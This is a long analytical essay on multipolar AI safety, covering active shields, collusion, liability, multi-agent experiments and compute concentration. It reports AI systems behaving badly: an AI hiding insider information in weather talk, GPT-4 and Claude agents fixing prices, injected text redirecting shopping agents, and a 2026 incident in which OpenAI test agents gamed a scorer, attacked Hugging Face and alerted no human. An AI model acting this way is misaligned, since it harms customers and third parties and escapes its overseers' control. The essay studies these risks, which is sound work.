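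The two approaches also conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow progress in AI but not halt it permanently. It also argues that deterrence becomes dangerously unstable if AI projects learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missiles would then be the only threat left. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann want computers that no attacker can break into. If the data centres of two hostile superpowers get them first, better security could make war more likely.

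### Specialised services

A takeover would be less of a worry if nobody needed a single all-purpose agent. Drexler argues that AI can become extremely capable as a collection of services, each doing a particular job with limited time and resources. No service needs a goal beyond its own task. In drug discovery, one service might propose molecules, a second might predict which are toxic, and a third might plan how to make the rest, with a chemist making the decisions between steps.

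Services could also take over more and more of AI research, since it consists largely of narrow technical tasks. The technology would then improve itself very quickly, but across an industry instead of inside one agent that rewrites its own code.

Drexler's argument depends more on limiting what any system pursues, and for how long, than on having many separate models. Although a few general-purpose models now do many of the jobs he assigned to specialists, a general model can still work as a set of services if each run has a narrow task and then ends.

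Those limits are under commercial pressure. Meta promises everyone a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, career and finances, which is far from a bounded task. A company that makes its systems stop for approval at every step will also lose customers to one that doesn't. A service that assigns work to other services is fairly close to the general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. Services probably reduce the need for such an agent without much reducing customer demand for one.

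### Watchers watching watchers

The active shield, which Drexler proposed in 1986, is the nearest thing to a police force in Foresight's proposals. It is a network of automatic devices that detect and stop attacks. The devices also watch each other, and if one malfunctions, the others act against it immediately. Peterson and colleagues describe the shield mainly as a defence against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, and the Foresight Institute chapter extends it to AI systems that control machinery.

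Peterson and colleagues want the design to be public and all parties to switch on the shield at the same moment, so that nobody has to trust one institution to run it. To protect privacy, the devices would reveal information to people only if they detected something on a list agreed in advance. William Binney started an early system like this, ThinThread, at the US National Security Agency. It kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without the protections. This supports spreading control of the shield, because a single operator can drop the safeguards whenever they become inconvenient.

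According to Peterson and colleagues, the finished shield would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", which is more or less what defines a state. The shield could still be decentralised in that many parties could own, house and operate the devices, but everyone on Earth would live under the same rules, with no way to opt out. Bitcoin also has many operators and one set of rules, but people who dislike those rules can use other money.

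The shield would therefore resemble a world government with a very short list of laws. Whether it would also be a singleton depends on who could change the list. If nobody could, any mistake in the list would be permanent, but if a majority could, that majority would control the monopoly of force and could use it for anything.

Decisions to use force raise a related problem. Suppose a hundred operators control the shield, and it acts only when a fixed number of them agree:

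| Operators who must agree | Corrupt operators needed to misuse the shield | Corrupt operators needed to paralyse it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 67 | 34 |
| 90 | 90 | 11 |

A higher threshold makes tyranny harder but obstruction easier. If all hundred operators use the same software, the table does not apply, because one flaw could give an attacker control of all of them. A vote may also take too long, since the shield is supposed to act at once. In practice the devices would have to decide by themselves, and whoever wrote their software would hold most of the power.

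Switching the shield on is harder still, because in the years before it works it could create the first-strike instability it is meant to end. Engineers could simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone could build it, which leaves time to design defences. But one side might be ready to build before the others and use its lead to attack. Even if no one wants a war, each side may strike because it fears that another will. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and admit that they "see no simple answer" to it.

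### Collusion

AI systems can keep one another in check only if they report each other's misconduct instead of colluding. Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of the people they serve or of third parties. For example, a city might use one AI system to approve building permits and another to audit the approvals. If the auditor overlooks bad permits in return for favours to its owner, the two systems are colluding and the city has no check on the approvals.

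Agents that collude usually need a shared interest, a way to coordinate, and a reason to expect the others to keep the secret. Coordination can be hard to spot. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was free to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out what this meant and gave investment advice accordingly. The experiment shows that these AIs could pass hidden messages, but not how often agents would do so without such a convenient set-up.

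Copies of a model may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. If two copies have the same training and see the same evidence, each can guess what the other will do and act on that guess.

Defenders of a multipolar world reply that conspiracies are fragile. Suppose ten independent systems could all gain by hiding an offence, but each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it anyway. The chance that all ten stay silent is 35 per cent, and adding ten more systems lowers it to 12 per cent. But if the systems are copies that always make the same choice, the chance of silence is 90 per cent however many there are. Diversity therefore matters more than the number of systems, and having thousands of owners provides little protection if they all run the same model.

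*Coordination and accountability*, the section on groups of agents in Foresight Institute's current call for projects, aims to build safeguards into the same structures that let agents cooperate. This makes sense for open records of who promised what, which help with both trade and audits. It is less promising for binding commitments between agents, because a commitment that makes an agent pay its debts could also make it keep a conspirator's secret. Experiments and incidents now provide some evidence of what real agents do when they have the chance to collude.

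### One system pulls ahead

Checks also fail if one party becomes stronger than all the others together, as the Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges. Each party benefits from rules that let it trade with the others as long as every party is small compared with the rest of the world. A party nearly as large as everyone else combined has much less to gain from the rules and less to fear from breaking them.

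Zuckerberg suggests that an AI that can improve itself might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If it ran on 1 per cent of the world's compute, it would then have the equivalent of 100 units of compute, while everyone else had 99. It would have become what he calls "the singular superintelligence we fear" without anyone building a larger data centre.

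His simplest solution is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at around the same time. The faster progress is, the closer together they would have to be. A laboratory three months behind the leader has 84 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every month. A delay that hardly matters today could therefore be decisive during a fast takeoff, which Peterson, Miller and Duettmann think is more likely than a slow one.

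Several self-improving systems might also restrain each other while ignoring people. Zuckerberg sees no clear way to count on a superintelligence being benevolent if people don't direct it. He therefore wants companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement, but to use most of it for goals that people choose. He doesn't explain what would make a company keep to that split once its rivals were catching up.

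Platformer finds it worrying that Zuckerberg's essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. That criticism is largely right. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment with their interests must already have been solved, since they wouldn't use agents they didn't trust. But people learn to trust an assistant because it behaves well in ordinary situations. The case that matters here is an assistant with the power to defy its users, and years of good service don't show what it would do then.

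### Attack, defence and d/acc

A balance among equals is stable only if each has the resources to defend itself. Zuckerberg points out that the police and the armed forces already have more weapons than criminals do, and he expects defenders to have more compute as well. This could be enough even if defence takes far more resources than attack. If stopping an attack takes ten times the resources needed to launch it, defenders with a hundred times the attackers' resources would still have ten times what they need.

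Extra compute helps defenders less if they are short of something else. Open-source maintainers already receive reports of flaws faster than they can repair them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker. Power stations, for example, run old software that their owners are slow to replace, and a new disease can cross the world long before factories produce a vaccine.

If a thousand organisations each have a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails. The others lose nothing if the attack steals files, but they may be harmed too if it releases a contagious virus from a laboratory. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons, though he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done serious damage with them. He would focus on controlling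 physical materials. That is sensible, but serious damage may have been rare partly because the work was difficult, and AI is likely to make it easier.

Buterin's d/acc movement, which he set out in a November 2023 essay, aims to change the balance between attack and defence by speeding up defensive technologies. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. A school air filter is a good example of the technology it favours, because it removes a pathogen whoever made it and can't be used to attack another school. A program that finds software flaws is a worse example, because it's equally useful to thieves until someone fixes the flaws.

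Purely defensive technologies would make a multipolar world much safer if they arrived in time. However, air filters take years to install in millions of buildings, and each building's owner pays the full cost while the neighbours get part of the benefit. It's also unclear what the equivalent of an air filter would be against an AI that persuades people to do what it wants. In January 2025 Buterin himself discussed a worldwide mechanism for use if defence falls behind. It could cut the available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare. That would be a very large power to create in order to keep power dispersed, even if many parties had to agree before anyone could use it.

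### Racing, and developers who stay outside

Competition pushes AI developers to move faster, even though it is supposed to restrain them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect racing to make developers less cautious. In his essay, Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months, that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk. A company that believes this will hesitate to spend two months on a safety test that its competitors skip.

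A voluntary agreement under which all developers run the test could leave every signatory better off, and sealed hardware that signs a record of each test could help them check that nobody cheats. But the agreement restrains only those who sign it, and an outsider gains more by carrying on when the signatories wait more faithfully.

Foresight's *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI* maps the technologies that a safe world of many AIs would need. It sorts them under five goals, including secure AI, private collaboration and a cooperative ecosystem, and links each capability to open problems and the groups working on them. When Foresight published the map, a commenter asked what would stop AGIs from working outside the system, and said this was the main reason for asking, "If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?" Even if every developer could make an AI obey, one of them might tell it to hide,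 improve itself and take over. The commenter argued that the scheme works only if it can keep every private entity from getting enough processors to do this. The number needed also falls as algorithms improve, and robots might one day build hidden factories. Someone put the question to the map's chatbot, and another comment described its answer as "kinda sycophantic", but nobody explained how the scheme would stop an AGI working outside it.

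The outsider may not need to train a model from scratch. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download and modify, reached frontier-level performance. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, even if they all agree to.

Still, someone with a powerful model could not necessarily defeat everyone else, who have powerful models too and far more computers to run them on. An outsider becomes a threat to the whole world only by pulling suddenly ahead or by using an attack that takes far fewer resources than the defence. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a disaster. If none of these disasters can be contained, the yearly risk is 3 per cent with three developers and 26 per cent with thirty. If the rest of the world can contain nineteen disasters in twenty, the risk with thirty developers falls to 1.5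 per cent, which is lower than the uncontained risk with three. Spreading AI more widely therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless containment improves too. Nobody has a good estimate of how well containment would work.

Preventing outsiders from existing would take close supervision of the world's processors, which is hard to reconcile with letting people use their own machines as they like. The same conflict arises over who should own the hardware.

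### Two meanings of decentralised alignment

"Decentralised alignment" can mean letting many parties choose an AI's values or letting many parties oversee what it does. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a manifesto that the AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, uses the phrase in the first sense. The company objects that a handful of laboratories decide the values of most AI. Each laboratory also uses its last model to train and judge the next one, so habits pass from model to model. The company argues that setting AI's values in one place creates a source of power that others will try to capture, however well its owners run it. It wants organisations to be able to change the weights of their own models, because prompts change surface behaviour but not deeper habits.

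In its call, Foresight uses the phrase in the second sense. It asks for agents that monitor and cross-check each other, and for checks and balances that no one party controls. The agents could all have the same values, as long as no single authority is responsible for catching their mistakes.

Either kind can exist without the other. A company might let a thousand schools each train their own version of its tutoring model, but be the only one able to monitor the versions and switch them off. The schools would choose the values but have no share in the oversight. Or one company might write a single set of values for everyone, while twenty independent bodies inspect the model and have the right to halt it.

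The first kind can make the second harder. Envisioning's glossary entry *Decentralized Alignment* (2026) warns that customised models may go into use with faults that a central laboratory would have caught, and that the range of possible behaviour may grow faster than any one monitoring system can follow. A customer who can train new values into a model can also remove its refusal to help with weapons. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the power to shape a model can be used for harm, and says it is researching safer models that users would still own.

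But variety in values would also make collusion less likely, since models from different places have less in common. A sensible compromise would let users change much about a model while independent inspectors test every version for a few dangerous abilities. Somebody would have to decide which abilities to test for, and that decision would again apply to everyone.

### Liability and insurance

Institutions can check AI developers without matching their computing power. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer first, and it can charge less if the developer takes precautions, much as fire insurers give discounts for sprinklers.

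Foresight's call presents insurance as a layer between self-governance by laboratories and government regulation. It criticises the lack of any rule requiring anyone to report an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test. Government action also caused problems, because researchers lost access to models overnight with little explanation. An insurer would provide another assessment of the risks. The main difficulty, which the call acknowledges, is that the worst accidents would cost far more than any insurer could pay.

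If a firm worth $50 billion releases a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its expected liability is 0.1 per cent of $50 billion, or $50 million. If it could remove the risk entirely by spending $200 million on safety, society would gain five times what the measure costs, but the firm would lose $150 million by adopting it.

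Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the firm had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the firm's expected cost would rise to $250 million and the safety measure would pay for itself. But someone would have to provide the $200 billion. Foresight's call mentions catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and mutuals, in which developers insure each other. The market in catastrophe bonds is much smaller than $200 billion. A mutual would give developers a strong reason to inspect one another, but if they all had the same flaw, they would all need to claim at once. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to use.

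The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making firms pay for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system steals $10 million in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. A court would award the victims their $10 million and add punitive damages based on the larger harm the firm risked. The firm would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it and kill the people it would have to compensate.

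In the example, these payments have to make up the missing $950 million of expected liability. That would take damages of $9.5 billion if a near miss has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and $95 billion, which the firm doesn't have, if the chance is 1 per cent. The remedy can close the whole gap only if near misses are at least nineteen times as likely as the catastrophe, and it doesn't cover disasters that come without warning. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that never happened, and firms would have a strong motive to hide their near misses. In the United States, the Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which for a theft of $10 million would usually mean less than $100 million.

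Robin Hanson's "foom liability" proposal, named after a slang word for an AI's explosive self-improvement, relies less on estimates of probability. The law would list warning signs, such as an AI improving itself, deceiving people or resisting its owners' control, and would multiply the damages once for each sign that contributed to an accident. With a multiplier of three, an accident that cost $10 million and involved four signs would result in damages of roughly $810 million. This would give developers a reason to avoid those features before anything went badly wrong.

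But legislators would have to choose the signs and the multiplier in advance, and a dangerous system that showed none of the signs would cost its maker nothing extra. Some of the signs are also features that customers want, such as an agent's ability to improve with use. Hanson's multiplier, like Weil's punitive damages, cannot take more from a firm than it owns. Neither would have much effect on a small group that modifies a downloaded model and has almost no assets, or on a developer in a country whose courts refuse to enforce the damages.

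## What experiments and incidents show about groups of AI agents

Whether AI systems can restrain one another depends partly on how they behave in groups, which researchers have begun to measure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two self-driving cars that each wait for the other at a junction. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to work together, like fishing fleets that empty a lake. Collusion, in the narrower sense used here, happens when agents work together where people want them to compete, like petrol stations that keep prices high.

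A high cooperation score is therefore good only if the cooperation benefits the right people. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want incompatible things. They also criticise developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

### Sharing a fishery

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can avoid conflict over a shared resource, such as a lake where five agents fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 units. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most twelve months.

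If the five agents take 10 units each, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing. If they take 12 each, the stock recovers only to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month they try to take 60 units when only 40 are left. They catch 160 units in total, compared with 600 in a year for agents who take 10 each.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of three scenarios. Even the best model sustained the resource for the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models being unable to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. If that is right, models that reason better should cooperate better, but newer results are mixed.

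In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models on a public-goods game, in which players pay into a pot that grows and is then split equally. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pot doubles. If all pay in everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps her $10 while the others pay, she ends up with $25 and they get $15 each. In SanctSim, the researchers' version of the game, players could also pay to punish free-riders. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, opted out of punishment and free-rode more than other models. This lowered their own earnings as well as the group's. A likely explanation is that careful reasoning about a single round favours free-riding, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also cites evidence that capable models can fail even when they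 lose nothing by coordinating.

Foresight's writers would presumably expect agents to do better if they could make binding rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives five agents this power in a version of the fishery. After choosing their catches, the agents discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. One setting has enough for everyone and another has only just enough. In the harshest setting, fishing alone cannot keep all five agents alive.

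The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. A program would have carried out any law that passed, so enforcement was not the obstacle. But some of the laws would have expelled a member, and the agents voiced ethical concern throughout, so the votes may reflect scruples as much as poor judgement. People facing the same choice might vote the same way. More extensive reasoning helped somewhat in this experiment, as did a treasury stocked in advance. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others, so an owner's instructions could probably change the outcome.

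### Dealing with strangers

When agents have many different owners, an agent will often meet partners and situations that its designers never saw. The Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, tested how well agents handle this. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams entered agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model with nine billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better model. The teams wrote the surrounding software, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation.

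The agents had to haggle over fruit, get friends to agree on a pub, decide whether to join a strike, and negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. They also played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on an imaginary reality show. In some runs, copies of an agent made up most of the group, while in others a single copy had to fit in with unfamiliar agents. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

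The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent, and most of the others roughly matched it or did worse. Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is the skill that mutual checks depend on most.

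These results are weak evidence about today's best models, because Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output. Several participants also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their software too closely to those scenarios. But the contest showed that success with familiar partners is poor evidence of success with new ones, which is a reason to distrust many of the simpler experiments.

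### An automated market

The librarian's assistant was supposed to save her money by comparing hundreds of laptop sellers. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI assistants bought meals or building work for up to 100 customers from agents representing up to 300 businesses. They ran each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open ones.

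Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as tacos and outdoor seating. The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it included everything the customer wanted, and at nothing otherwise. If a meal cost $20 on average, a customer who got everything for $18 gained $22, while one who paid $18 for a meal without the outdoor seating lost $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when an ideal search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about the amenities. This is decent evidence that agents can save people trouble by asking sellers questions.

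However, customers' total gain fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. It fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its choices did not improve.

The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. This gave the fastest seller an advantage of ten to thirty times over slower ones. In such a market, businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. A program that made the assistant wait for several offers might largely fix this, but the owner would have to know about the problem.

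Some of the simulated businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with invented awards, false warnings about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two of the smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The difference suggests that developers can make agents much harder to fool, though customers with cheaper assistants may get less protection.

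Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives between customers and their assistants. The simulation used artificial data and left out much of what deters real sellers from cheating. Neither the agents nor the market learned from past dealings, so a seller who cheated could not lose a good reputation.

### Helping people agree

AI may also help people who disagree find terms they can all accept. The best-known trial used the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to select a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it.

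The study had 5,734 participants. In direct comparisons, they preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage. Their views tended to converge after the discussion. The successful statements took account of minority objections. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

Later projects took such methods outside the laboratory. In one that Andrew Konya and colleagues reported in 2025, about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used language models and repeated rounds of voting to write joint statements. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported the final statements. This is encouraging because they were written during a war, but peacebuilders already wanted to find common ground. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast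 more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarise the results. Neither project had a comparison group working without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement was due to AI.

Agreeing on a statement is also easier than striking a bargain. These participants didn't have to give up land, money or power to support the text, and nobody had to enforce it afterwards. The trials support the idea that AI can find wording many people accept, but they relied on central organisers to choose the system and the procedure. If two hostile governments used such a mediator, each would want to know who had trained it.

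### Agreeing at the customer's expense

The ability to reach agreement is harmful when sellers use it to raise prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being instructed to collude. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

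Language models can do the same without a long period of trial and error. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods, and ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Neither set told the agents to collude, but prices rose above the competitive level with both. Seemingly harmless differences in wording affected how far prices rose.

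Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices, so they may have misclassified some stations. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the software were weakening competition rather than just helping stations predict demand.

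More recent agents can collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three rival vending-machine operators to fix prices. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single simulation in which Andon Labs told each agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. But the rivals ran on different models, which suggests that model variety alone may not prevent collusion.

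These agents may be perfectly loyal to their owners, but customers who had no part in the deal pay for it. Societies therefore normally use competition law to override such agreements.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 produced far more elaborate cooperation than any of these experiments. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, in a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

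The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks tried to get a passing score anyway. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to evade.

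The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others developed rules for reserving shared files and vetoing risky steps. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages so others could verify who sent them. Many agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. But coordination sometimes broke down. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to object to a high-stakes step, heard nothing and went ahead.

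This incident looks very different from the fishery, partly because the agents were sharing information instead of fish. If one agent discovered a way to cheat, the others could use it without leaving less for the discoverer. Their tasks also gave most of them the same aim. In the terms used by Hammond and colleagues, they had a coordination problem but little conflict, so the incident does not show that such agents would share a scarce resource.

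Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. One agent decided to stay out because it judged the activity malicious. When an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied. Agents could evidently restrain one another on particular points while continuing with the attack.

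No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead, treating the group as the authority. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1 per cent or the agents' choices were closely linked. An obvious channel for reporting might have changed the result, and one would be easy to provide in future tests.

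About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because they were similar systems working on similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not examine whether this caused the behaviour.

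The incident is therefore strong evidence that having many agents is not the same as having a system of checks. It does not show whether systems from different developers, working for owners with opposed interests, would have exposed the attack. Hugging Face came closest to acting as an independent check when it cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, but most had already stopped, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. Hugging Face was also defending itself, which requires less public spirit than reporting an attack on someone else.

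Some details may be wrong or missing. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They admit that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes every cut that was important to its conclusions.

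### Premises with and without evidence

Researchers have tested fairly directly whether AI can make some deals and agreements easier to reach, and found that it can, with qualifications. They have also begun to test whether agents will adopt rules that preserve a shared resource, and the early results are discouraging. The claim that AI systems can join civilisation under the same rules as people has been tested much less, because most of these experiments include only AI agents, usually with equal powers.

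In GovSim, every agent has the same role and the same right to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces SovSim, a simulation in which one agent has a formal right to take everything left in the shared pool. The paper reports finding no earlier experiment of this kind with language models. The Foresight argument depends more on such unequal cases than on contests between equals. A thorough test would include people as the weaker party and let the stronger party refuse to trade.

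The premise that independently owned systems will expose one another's misconduct remains almost untested. Experimenters often remove the variety it depends on. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses a single model for each team so that differences in ability don't produce leaders or victims. This design suits a study of relationships between agents, but it cannot show whether different models would restrain each other.

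A better experiment would have agents from several developers audit one another's work, give them a clear way to report misconduct, and reward them for keeping quiet. Researchers could then compare mixed groups with groups of copies of one agent, gradually raising the reward for silence. If the mixed groups reported misconduct much more often, that would be the first solid evidence for mutual checks between AI systems. It would not show that those checks would survive a sudden jump in one system's ability, or that a society relying on them would keep serving people for decades.

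Independent researchers may struggle to run such tests at a realistic scale. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits, four times the top of Foresight's typical grant range, just to study an incident that had already happened.

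## What decentralised computing is and what it can do

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used free computing credits, which gave them temporary access to somebody else's machines. Foresight wants researchers to have their own machines, as part of a wider move towards decentralised computing. Decentralised computing covers arrangements with little in common, because people can spread out the ownership, location or control of computers without spreading out the other two.

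### Ownership, location and control

Control here means the power to decide what the hardware runs and to switch it off. Four common arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Where it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model across several sites | The company | Many places | The company |
| A home cluster | The user | One home | The user |
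| A network of volunteers | Many people | Many places | Mostly the project's organisers, though any volunteer can leave |
| A rented cloud machine running an open-weight model | A cloud company | The company's data centre | The tenant, until the company ends the lease |

A company that trains one model at a dozen sites decentralises its electricity supply but little else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, describes such a run in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The run would draw 10 gigawatts at sites spread over thousands of kilometres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats such runs as a separate development from communities that train models over the internet, although the same technical advances make both possible.

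A single home cluster is about as centralised as computing can be, since one person owns and controls all of it in one room. Home clusters decentralise the world's computing only if a great many people have them.

Someone who rents a cloud machine can choose an open-weight model, retrain it and keep her questions from the model's developer. But she can't stop the cloud company from raising the price or giving the machine to a customer it prefers. Some of the most powerful AI developers are in a similar position, though they presumably have better contracts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on a few giant cloud companies for compute.

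The Institute for Decentralized AI uses a broader definition, under which AI is decentralised if one or more of five things, and ideally all of them, are distributed: data, compute, governance, oversight and benefits. This is a useful list of what people might want to share, and it includes things that a description of the hardware leaves out, such as who profits. But "one or more" makes the definition too broad. The company with a dozen sites might qualify, because its compute is distributed across locations. The Institute also gives "agent swarms" as an example, which seems to include the 1,200 agents, all run by OpenAI, that met on the message board before the Hugging Face attack. The Institute's launch notice, *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford*, sets a much stricter standard of "No single switch or owner".

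Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, are closer to the strict version. They want people to be able to combine data and computing power without a central organiser, much as anyone can start a website by following the web's technical standards. They don't consider federated learning, in which hospitals, for example, train a shared model without pooling their records, decentralised enough, because a coordinator still decides who takes part. This standard is hard to meet in practice, but it is sensible, since a coordinator who can exclude people has most of the power that decentralisation is meant to disperse.

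### Five companies and 71 per cent

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for local-compute projects, states that five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. It gives no source, but the figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025. The companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and their combined share rose from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

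The estimate is reliable for the general picture, but its second digit means little. Epoch AI's own newsletter gives the same five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The underlying data cover major buyers' purchases of AI chips and do not include every owner. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. The data also stop at the end of 2025, so they don't quite support Foresight's use of the present tense.

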